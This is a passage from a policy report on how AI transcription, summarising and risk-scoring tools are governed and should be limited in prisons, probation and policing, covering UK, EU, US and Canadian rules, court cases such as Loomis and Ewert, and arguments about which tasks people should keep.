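Law enforcement bodies used to need specific legal authority to let software make such decisions. They can now do so by default, but they must tell the person affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and have a human intervene. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, they still need the person's explicit consent or legal authority. They can withhold these safeguards for certain reasons, such as to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable.

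The Act doesn't fully define meaningful involvement, but anyone deciding whether a human was meaningfully involved must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can also make regulations about particular cases. In 2018 European data protection regulators issued more detailed guidance on the earlier rules, which then also applied in the UK. Under that guidance, a token check was not enough, and the reviewer had to consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

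In 2023 the EU's highest court decided a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, but they can take it into account. By the same reasoning, a risk score could count as the decision if officers almost always followed it.

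The summariser would rarely come under these rules, because drafting a note is not a significant decision. The flagging tool would also fall outside them if an officer really decided what to do about each banner. If a banner automatically changed the man's appointments from monthly to weekly, the rules could apply, provided the change was serious enough to count as significant. They could still apply if a manager approved each change without opening the file.

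Prisons make many decisions that could test this boundary. Prison Reform Trust says that the tool estimating prisoners' future violence supports about 50,000 initial decisions on security category and 83,000 reviews a year, and that about 2,000 people use it each month. Each user therefore makes between five and six decisions a month on average, so staff may have time to look beyond the estimate. The ministry could show whether they do so by publishing how often staff choose a different category from the one the software suggests.

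Under the Data Protection Act 2018, law enforcement bodies must, as far as possible, distinguish facts about a person from "personal assessments" of that person. "He missed Tuesday's appointment" is a fact, while "he is avoiding supervision" is an assessment. If an AI summariser writes both in the same confident tone, the officer should separate them before she approves the note. She should also delete any assessment she doesn't share, because otherwise the file will attribute it to her.

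### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, including the UK. In October 2024, its ministers adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5, on AI in prisons and probation. The recommendation is not binding, so a prisoner can't sue a government simply for ignoring it. But the European Court of Human Rights sometimes refers to such recommendations when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, which is binding.

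Under the recommendation, prisons and probation services should have a clear legal basis for using AI and use it only when necessary and proportionate. They should prevent discrimination, protect personal data, train staff and keep human contact at the centre of their work. The Council of Europe's draft explanatory report adds that a staff shortage alone doesn't justify replacing human contact with machines.

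The draft report also sets out rights to human review, an effective remedy and meaningful information about the part AI played. These rights cover decisions "taken or informed by" AI, which is much broader than the British test. The flagging tool clearly informs a decision if an officer acts on its banner. The summariser arguably does too, if a manager recalls someone to prison after reading a note it drafted. On that reading, the service should tell the man that AI helped write the note and let him ask a person to review the recall. The report allows exceptions where other legitimate interests outweigh these rights.

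The report also says that people should be told of any recommendation AI makes about them and how it reached it, and that suppliers' trade secrets should not prevent public scrutiny. The flagging tool's supplier would therefore have to explain the logic behind a banner, even if the details were commercially valuable.

### High-impact AI in the US federal government

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules for federal agencies' use of AI. AI counts as "high-impact" under these rules when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them and train the staff who operate them. They must also provide human oversight and a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to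 comply or stop using the system, unless a senior official granted a waiver.

The Justice Department can class an AI tool as high-impact even if its work looks clerical. FedScoop counted 315 AI uses in the department's 2025 list, 31% more than the year before. The department classed 114 of them, or 36%, as high-impact. These include PATTERN, the tool that affects whether prisoners can use their time credits. They also include a project the department was still exploring, which would summarise expert reports and depositions and find duplicate claims in civil cases.

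Classifying software as high-impact doesn't prove that an agency has managed its risks. The Justice Department gave that classification to facial recognition software that the US Marshals Service was considering for finding duplicate prisoner records, but it left every risk management entry blank. Some of the work may not have been due because the software was not yet in use, but the public could not tell what safeguards the service planned.

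The flagging tool would be high-impact if officers relied heavily on the banner when setting someone's level of supervision. The summariser's classification would depend on how staff used its notes, since a manager could base a decision on a note alone. Agencies should therefore consider everyone who will use the text, including people who never see the tool. The federal rules don't bind state prisons, which hold most American prisoners.

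### State laws on police reports

California and Utah require police to disclose when AI helped write a report and require an officer to confirm that he or she has checked it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. California also requires the report to name the AI program. Police there must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, and must record who used the program and which audio or video it drew on.

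These laws apply whether or not the software predicts anything. If police used either invented tool to write a report, they would have to disclose that. Neither law covers a probation officer's case notes, although a false statement in those notes could also help send someone to prison.

A defence lawyer who reads a disclosure knows to look for errors but not where they are. The saved draft that California requires is more useful, because she can compare it with the recording and the final report. If all three differ on what the defendant said, she can ask the officer why.

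In late 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told Seattle-area police forces not to use AI to draft reports, according to Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025). They had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. The instruction is not a law, but police have good reason to follow it because the prosecutors' office decides whether to bring their cases to court.

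Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* reports that the White House has called for a federal policy that would override state AI laws. The state laws on police reports might survive, because the president's December 2025 order on the subject said the proposed legislation should not override state laws on governments' own use of AI.

### The Council on Criminal Justice's framework

American agencies can also use voluntary guidance from the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan policy organisation. Its task force on AI includes police leaders, civil rights advocates, technology developers and people who have been in prison. In March 2026 it published *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, a framework to help agencies decide whether to adopt an AI tool.

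The agency first checks for uses it should reject unless it can remove the danger. These include software that decides questions of liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, and software that impairs someone's right to contest a decision. The agency then classes the tool's risk as low or substantial. The risk is probably substantial if the tool influences decisions such as sentencing or parole, processes sensitive personal data, affects access to services or could contribute to wrongful detention.

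Both invented tools would probably count as substantial risks. The flagging tool influences supervision, and the summariser records what people say about their health, addictions and families, information that New Zealand's corrections staff may not enter into Copilot. The framework sets a deliberately low threshold, suggesting that substantial risk could start at 4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

The agency also judges the tool's potential benefit by weighing evidence of better performance, the quality of that evidence, the views of users and affected communities, and cost. It should compare the tool with the best alternative use of the same money. A benefit counts for less if the agency saves time while other people bear the risk of errors. High ratings from staff would count in Justice Transcribe's favour, but the ministry's assumption that it saves ten minutes per meeting would be weak evidence.

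When a tool's risk is substantial, the agency can go ahead only if the benefit is also substantial, with strict safeguards and written approval from its head. If the benefit is low, it should generally not use the tool. The PDF version of the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) lists the safeguards, which include a pilot that compares the tool with current practice, independent validation, a record of every time staff override the tool and why, and a full reassessment every year. People should be able to find out how the agency used AI in their case, add information and challenge the decision.

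The framework defines human oversight more fully than the British law does. Under the framework, the reviewer needs information, enough time, training, the authority to override the tool, documentation and accountability. A probation service could test its practice against this list. If officers have the recording and the authority to change a draft but no time to check it, the review isn't meaningful by the Council's definition.

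In September 2026 the task force introduced three hypothetical cases in *Critical Case Studies*, applying the framework to police report-writing tools, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and AI that helps state prisons classify prisoners. The studies don't endorse or reject any product. The task force explains that the same technology can raise different questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose and with how much oversight. Under the EU's approach, by contrast, a provider's description of its product largely determines the classification.

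### Loomis and Ewert

Courts have also set conditions on how officials use scores. The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores properly because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret.

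In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. Judges can't use its scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider the scores when deciding whether someone can live safely in the community, but not as the deciding factor. They must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence.

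Any pre-sentence report containing the scores must warn judges about the tool's weaknesses, including that its method is secret, that there was no validation study in Wisconsin at the time, and that research suggests it might overstate the risk posed by minority defendants. A warning is better than nothing, but a judge can't use it to work out how wrong a particular score might be.

The court thought Loomis could contest his scores to some extent, because he could check the answers and public records that went into them. For example, a defendant could correct a wrong number of convictions, but he couldn't find out whether the formula gave them too much weight.

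In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, argued before the Supreme Court of Canada that five psychological and risk assessment tools might not work properly for Indigenous prisoners. Canadian law requires the federal prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. The government argued that this duty didn't cover the tools' results.

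The majority disagreed. The service had known for years about concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous people but had not done the research to address them. It broke the law by continuing to use the tools without taking reasonable steps to check their accuracy. The court didn't find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

*Loomis* would be relevant to the flagging tool if a banner appeared in a pre-sentence report, though the ruling concerns COMPAS and binds only Wisconsin's courts. It has little to do with a summariser that gives no score. The Canadian duty covers any information the prison service uses about a prisoner, so it would apply to both invented tools and to criminal profiles drafted by AI. If the service started using the software from its recent trial without testing it further for bias, a prisoner could rely on *Ewert*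 to challenge it.

### Responsibility for a wrong record

McClory-Tiarks and colleagues worry that when AI contributes to a harmful decision, it may be unclear whether to blame the practitioner, the organisation or the developer. For an inaccurate record, the rules usually identify someone:

| Where | Who answers for the record | How the person can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The agency answers for accuracy and for how staff use the tool. The provider answers for the design of a high-risk tool. | He can request a correction or complain to a regulator. If a decision relied on a high-risk tool, he will also be able to ask for an explanation of its role. |
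| England and Wales | The organisation that controls the data, which is usually the Ministry of Justice for prisons and probation | He can request a correction, complain to the data protection regulator or go to court, where he can also seek compensation. |
| US federal prisons | The Bureau of Prisons | He can use its internal complaints process. The bureau has exempted its main prisoner records from the usual federal right to correction. |
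| California police reports | The officer who signs the report | The defence can question the officer and ask for the first AI draft. |
| Canadian federal prisons | The prison service | He can request a correction. If the service refuses, it must attach a note of his request to the record. |

The Ministry of Justice developed Justice Transcribe itself, so it can't refer complaints to an outside company. Officers also answer to their managers for the notes they approve. That could be unfair if managers gave them too little time to check, so an investigation into a serious error should cover workloads as well as the officer's conduct.

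Rights to correction can be hard to use. Prison Reform Trust, which runs an advice service for prisoners, says that prisoners struggle to get wrong or outdated information removed from their OASys reports. Staff may have copied an error into several reports, which makes its source difficult to find. British law requires a law enforcement body that corrects personal data to tell the organisations it sent the data to, and they must correct their copies too. But the body has to know where the information went, which is hard to trace once a colleague has reworded it.

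A prisoner also has to know that the error exists. Staff may lawfully withhold parts of a file, for example to protect a victim or an informant. The trust is particularly concerned about security intelligence on Muslim and minority ethnic prisoners, who cannot effectively challenge it. If software summarises this intelligence, a prisoner may see his new security category without seeing a false report behind it.

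Disputed opinions are harder to correct than disputed facts, because a person can't prove that he has "good insight into his offending". Canada's rule for refused corrections partly solves this by keeping his objection with the record.

### The proposed probation checklist

Police in England and Wales have a responsible AI checklist from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents senior officers. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that probation have its own version. They argue that probation's use of AI could affect someone's supervision, family life and rehabilitation for years, whereas police often use AI for detection and operational decisions.

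The checklist would be compulsory before the service adopted a tool, and staff would keep it up to date while they used the tool. It should protect practitioners as well as the rights of people on probation, and help the service evaluate a tool and withdraw it if it caused harm. The researchers want the service to publish the checklist, but they don't specify its questions, so how strict it would be is still unknown.

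A compulsory checklist could cover tools that the other rules barely regulate. The summariser makes no automated decision under British law, and the EU's Act would probably not class it as high-risk. Under a checklist, the probation service could still have to publish the summariser's error rates for different accents before the rollout, name the person responsible for investigating serious mistakes, and set the error rate at which it would stop using the tool. A new version that added risk banners could require a fresh assessment.

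The checklist would have no legal force unless Parliament or ministers gave it some, and the service could fill it in carelessly, just as a busy officer might approve a note. Inspectors could reduce that risk by comparing the published answers with what happens in probation offices. They could start with Justice Transcribe, which every officer already has.

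## Arguments about where the line should fall

Even with a strict checklist, the probation service would have to decide which work people should do. Those who have addressed this question draw the line in five different places, and nearly all accept some use of AI.

### Five answers

Most officials divide the work by type of task, giving office work to software and judgement to people. Herrera and British ministers take this view. In answer to an MP's question, Jake Richards said the transcription pilots would free staff time for "direct engagement and case management", according to Parallel Parliament's *Probation* (2025). In a survey by the Moritz Center (2026) at the University of Texas, social workers rated AI as highly useful for documents and reports but no substitute for professional judgement.

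This line is easy for busy staff to follow, and it leaves plenty of work for software. Meers and colleagues cite an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on text, including notes, emails and forms. The difficulty is telling office work from judgement. Herrera points out in Corrections1 that summarising reports on a use of force differs from deciding whether the force was justified. But if the summary leaves out that the prisoner had already dropped his weapon, the person deciding may well reach the wrong conclusion.

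Others would draw the line by consequence, with the most care taken where someone's liberty or safety is at stake. Prison Reform Trust comes closest to this view. It told Parliament's human rights committee that the ministry's tools could affect prisoners' rights to life, to liberty, and to freedom from degrading treatment and discrimination. It wants an independent outsider to be able to order a prison to remove inaccurate data and then review the decision, but it doesn't ask for a ban. A stricter version of this view would have a person do any work on which liberty or safety depends.

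The best argument for drawing the line by consequence is that routine entries can do great harm. While working with the ministry's data, the trust found that staff often misrecord the type of sentence someone is serving or the terms of their release. It suspects the rules are too complicated for the staff who apply them. But almost anything in a prisoner's file could one day affect their liberty, so applying this test strictly might leave very little for software to do.

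A line based on content would let software record exactly what people say, but not select or interpret it. The social workers who used their tools only for transcription worked this way. One carer in the Meers experiment wrote "I think recording is fine", but wanted a person to note someone's tone and reactions. According to the Probation Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute's study found that generating documents with these tools creates new ways to misrepresent people in official records. A transcript is also easier to check than a summary because anyone can compare it with the audio, whereas two careful officers might summarise the same meeting differently. Managers could enforce this line by switching off the summary feature.

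Another view is that there should be no fixed line, and each task should go to whichever does it better, people or AI. Bruff reports in *Fixing social care's AI conflicts* that Keir Starmer, as prime minister, said nobody should spend substantive time on a task that AI can do "better, quicker and to the same high quality and standard". Starmer's rule doesn't specify who would measure the quality. A more careful version would have independent auditors compare people and software on the same work, and return the task to people if the software got worse.

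Supporters of auditing can point out that fixed lines sometimes keep poor human work in place. In the emergency department test, doctors' handwritten notes left out far more than the AI drafts did, and inspectors judged only 28% of probation risk assessments adequate. But auditors need to know what a good result looks like, and they can count wrong dates much more easily than they can measure whether an officer understood why a man stopped turning up.

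The last argument is that writing the note is part of forming the judgement. Luke Geoghegan of the British Association of Social Workers (BASW) told Social Care Today (2025) that professionals often learn to weigh evidence by taking notes and writing them up, because "that's where the thought process occurs". An Open University article makes the same case and adds that social workers also communicate their values and build relationships through writing.

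An officer who starts to write "he missed three appointments because" may realise that she never asked him why. If an AI draft supplies a reason, she may not notice that she doesn't know. But plenty of notes need little thought, and an officer can also think a case through with a colleague. Nobody has shown how much judgement probation officers lose when they stop writing first drafts, so the view that writing helps them think rests mainly on professional experience.

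### Six tasks compared

Applied strictly, the five answers divide six common tasks as follows. "Software" includes ordinary programs as well as AI.

| Task | Type of task | Consequence | Content | Audit | Writing as thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment letter | Software | Software, but a person checks the date | Software | Software | Software |
| Meeting transcript | Software | Software, but a person checks any passage used in a decision | Software | Software, if it is accurate for all accents | Software |
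| Meeting summary | Software drafts it | Person | Person | Undecided until someone tests it | Person |
| Chronology for a parole report | Software drafts it | Person | Person chooses the events | Software, if it misses fewer events | Person |
| Release-date calculation | Software | Person | Software, after a person interprets the warrants | Software | Software |
| Summary of suicide-watch observations | Software drafts it | Person | Person | Person, until tests support a change | Person |

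All five would let software write the appointment letter. A wrong date could still make a man miss his appointment, which could be a first step towards recall to prison, so somebody should check the date. A simple template that copies it from the officer's diary would be safer than a language model, which might change it.

They also broadly agree on transcripts, but they split over the meeting summary, which is already the most common use of AI in English probation. It counts as office work if you go by the type of task, but it also determines what colleagues will read, may later support a recall, and replaces writing the officer would have done herself. The ministry could resolve part of this dispute by publishing an audit that compares summaries with recordings.

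Preparing a chronology takes judgment about which events to include, as well as the clerical work of putting them in order. Suppose software picks 30 entries from a file of 500 and includes three missed appointments in March, but not the note that the man's mother died that month. The parole panel would see a decline and no reason for it. Listing all 500 entries would avoid the problem, but few panel members would read them. In the Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly* (2026), Bradley Read explores how parole dossiers can shape a prisoner's identity and diminish his agency, so the choice of events may also affect how he sees himself. The officer could choose the events, then have software find the source and date for each one.

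Drawing the line strictly by consequence would leave the calculation of release dates to humans, because a prisoner's liberty depends entirely on it. But having clerks do the calculation by hand would probably keep more people in prison for too long.

The suicide-watch summary, by contrast, looks more clerical than it is. If staff check a prisoner four times an hour, they make 96 entries a day. A model could reduce these to "settled overnight, no concerns" and leave out the entry recording that he was sitting awake on the floor at 3am. Under every answer except the one based on task type, staff would write the summary, at least for now. Software could still help by showing every entry unaltered and in order, and marking any gaps.

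The type of task is a poor guide to the danger, because three of these six jobs look like paperwork but involve choices that could change a decision. Drawing the line by content comes closer to the right answer for those three, provided staff can still use software for arithmetic and for searching the file.

### Deciding from a machine summary

A manager deciding whether to send a man back to prison might read only a half-page summary that AI drafted from his file. She can disagree with the summary, and she signs the decision. People give several reasons for wanting a human to decide, and the summary affects each reason differently.

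One reason is that people want to be heard. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 students a work target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke too late to change anything still thought the process fairer than those who never spoke did, but those who spoke beforehand thought it fairest. So people value being listened to for its own sake, and more so when it might affect the result.

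The man in the example has spoken to his officer, who may have listened carefully. But if the summary omits his explanation, the manager can't consider it, and the man may never find out that it was left out. Adding two or three sentences in his own words would largely solve this, and the manager could read them in less than a minute.

He should also be able to get an explanation of the decision. The manager can give reasons, but they will come from the summary. He can answer "missed appointments on 3 and 10 March" more easily than "repeated non-compliance", which gives no details. If every statement in the summary has a date and a source, she can explain her decision properly. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues worry that staff will have to defend outputs that they can't explain or challenge. That is more likely with a complex risk score than with a summary, because an officer can compare a summary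 with the file.

People don't always explain themselves well either. The trust's own research found that prisoners serving long sentences were often confused when staff told them to reduce their "risk", because nobody had made clear what kind of risk, to whom or in what circumstances. Prisons mostly seemed to want them to follow the rules, while probation staff and the Parole Board wanted evidence of personal change. Some prisoners spent years in the middle of their sentences in what they called "nothing time".

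Accountability is harder to preserve. The manager's name is on the decision, but it would be unfair to blame her for missing a fact that the summary gave her no reason to look for. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors in AI notes. If an agency expects managers to rely on summaries, it should take responsibility for the errors that reliance makes likely.

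Dignity is the vaguest of these reasons, but many people feel it strongly. A Prindle Institute (2021) article argues that replacing a judge with a computer would be dystopian even if the computer could predict behaviour with complete accuracy. It quotes the writer Hillman, who thinks sentencing is "more art than science". Prison Reform Trust asks whether a prisoner's similarity to other people in a dataset is a fair basis for deciding where he lives and whether he progresses. Experienced officers also judge people by comparing them with others, but they can notice when someone doesn't fit the pattern.

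Some of these arguments would be weaker if AI summaries led to more accurate decisions. Suppose managers who read whole files wrongly recall 60 people to prison in every 1,000 cases, and managers who read AI summaries wrongly recall 40. Insisting on whole files would then wrongly return 20 more people to prison for every 1,000 cases, and anyone who believes dignity requires this should be willing to explain why to those people.

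But even with better predictions, a manager must still decide how much risk is acceptable, and whether a dying parent excuses a missed appointment. If software gives weight to such an excuse, someone still has to decide whether it is true. The person affected also has a reasonable claim to argue these points with a manager who can change her mind. She doesn't need to read all 500 entries, but when deciding whether to imprison him, she should at least read his account and the entries that count most heavily against him.

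### What the public and supervised people say

Surveys mostly find public support for using AI to take notes and opposition to letting it make decisions. In research by NHS North East and North Cumbria, some people liked AI saving doctors time by writing notes, but many didn't want it to make big decisions in serious situations such as end-of-life care or mental health. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) concludes that public support for AI notes requires trust, confidence and transparency.

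The carers' experiment gives a more detailed picture. In the story they read, a nervous person called Alex cries during an assessment at home. The researchers measured net agreement, which is the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed:

| Statement | Handwritten or typed notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process treated Alex as a person | 53 | 27 | −17 |
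| It gave Alex enough control | 18 | 6 | −44 |
| It respected Alex's privacy | 53 | 15 | −3 |
| It was transparent | 35 | 41 | −20 |

Checked AI notes had a small lead on transparency, which could easily be due to chance. In written comments, even the most enthusiastic carers wanted a human to stay involved, and others wanted the person being assessed to receive the summary and correct it. These carers had read that the social worker checked the notes, and they might be less reassured if they knew how many errors clinicians miss.

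The charity Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* also describes a test of public opinion on Magic Notes. An executive at Beam, which sells the tool, told Social Enterprise UK that 86% of the public thought it would benefit social care as a whole. This is the seller's account of the result, and someone could think a tool is good for social care in general without wanting it used at their own assessment.

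None of these surveys covered what people on probation think about AI notes. The trust's work with prisoners suggests that many would want to know what their file contains and how to correct it. The trust recommends telling people in simple language whenever an algorithm contributes to a decision, since many prisoners struggle to read.

### Unions and the cost of refusing

UNISON, which represents some probation staff, accepts that AI can bring opportunities for its members, but warns that it could threaten their jobs and help employers monitor them (motion in *Negotiating Around the Introduction of Artificial Intelligence in Police, Probation and CAFCASS*, 2024). The union wants collective agreements that cover these dangers and give staff a share of any savings.

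Napo, the specialist probation union, has opposed replacing meetings with machines. IBB Law's *Napo hits out at probation machine* describes an old proposal to have people on probation answer a machine's questions instead of reporting to staff. Napo's Harry Fletcher called the plans "extraordinary" and said many members had thought they were a hoax. According to an internal policy document, the machine might not detect when someone had become more dangerous.

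The probation union Napo is currently in dispute over pay and workloads. LBC's *Probation staff vote to strike amid ‘serious anger’ as workloads worsen* reports that 75% of members who voted in a ballot on workloads supported strikes. Napo says its members work thousands of hours of unpaid overtime. The Justice Gap's *Union warns probation conditions ‘untenable’ as tagging expansion looms* reports that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found probation officers had been working at 118% of capacity on average.

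If officers this busy have to write every note themselves, some notes will be late or very short, and officers will have less time to visit people or call a worried relative. An officer with dyslexia may need the tool more than her colleagues. Refusing AI therefore has drawbacks for people under supervision as well as for officers.

At the ministry's assumed rate, Justice Transcribe saves the average user about 40 minutes a week. Someone on a 37-hour week who is working at 118% of capacity has nearly seven extra hours of work, so the tool saves about a tenth of that excess. The actual saving may be smaller, since BASW's guidance warns against overestimating the time AI saves when staff have to check and correct the text, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*.

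Napo also objects to a plan to stop practitioners using the tool that measures their workloads. Officers use it to show that they have too much to do. Without the tool, they would find it harder to challenge managers who assumed that AI had freed them to take more cases.

A probation service that refused all AI would still receive text written by it, because officers rely on information from social care and GPs. The charity CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care and that 98% of GPs have access to it. Refusing AI would also encourage some staff to use chatbots secretly, as happened in New Zealand. Allowing transcription under clear rules, with officers free to write the summary themselves, would avoid most of these problems.

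### How clerical tools lead to decisive ones

Rowland, Shah and Chandra, in *AI in Corrections*, observe that the debate grows more intense as AI moves from routine work towards sentencing and how staff enforce sentences. Critics fear that accepting the first will lead to the second. That could happen in a series of small steps:

1. Software drafts every meeting note under the same headings, including one for compliance.
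2. Managers ask it to record compliance as good, mixed or poor, so that they can compare cases.
3. A weekly list shows them everyone whose rating has fallen.
4. The software starts suggesting closer supervision for people on the list.
5. Officers who disagree with a suggestion have to write down why.

An officer still makes every decision at the end of this process, and each step has a sensible reason. The second step matters most because it turns a description of a meeting into data that other software can count.

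Agencies have already extended tools in similar ways. The Violence in Prisons Estimator helps staff find prisoners who need extra support or monitoring, but its estimates also feed into the software that suggests security categories. The name of Louisiana's TIGER, Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry, suggests a tool for helping people leave prison, yet it now prevents some prisoners from applying for parole. Congress asked for PATTERN to help with rehabilitation programmes and time credits. In March 2020, the US attorney general told federal prisons to consider its scores when choosing whom to send home during the pandemic.

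These tools produced scores from the start, so they show how easily people can put a score to new uses. They don't prove that a transcription tool will become a scoring tool. So far, Justice Transcribe has mostly spread to new settings while doing the same job. The Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims* describes the plan to test it on court hearings, which would bring it no closer to making decisions. The ministry is also testing a similar tool for immigration judges' case notes. But it plans AI legal assistants that would help with case analysis, where clerical work starts to become legal judgement.

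In England, the government's plans and its sentencing review openly propose predictive tools, so a move from paperwork into decisions would hardly be accidental. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues conclude that expansion beyond administrative work is already under way. They also warn of function creep, in which an agency collects data for one purpose and uses it for another, such as policing or immigration enforcement. People under supervision who expect this will tell their officers less, which will make the officers' notes less useful for supervising them.

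Agencies can stop at any of these steps or return to an earlier one. Dutch probation stopped using OxRec in 2026, but only after it had used the tool for about eight years and an inspection had found the errors. Prison Reform Trust wants the inspectorates and the ombudsman to have stronger powers. It complains that scrutiny of risk work in prisons is focused too much on whether staff completed a process and too little on how well they did it.

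Probation could also require new approval whenever a tool starts producing a new kind of output, even if its name and supplier stay the same. Adding a compliance rating to Justice Transcribe would then need its own tests and published reasons. A collective agreement of the kind UNISON wants could give staff a say before such a change.

A technical limit might work better than rules that people have to remember. If the transcription tool can't read the rest of a man's file, it can't compare today's meeting with earlier ones or warn that he is getting worse. And if the system stores its notes only as ordinary text, without ratings, someone would have to build and pay for a separate tool to score them.
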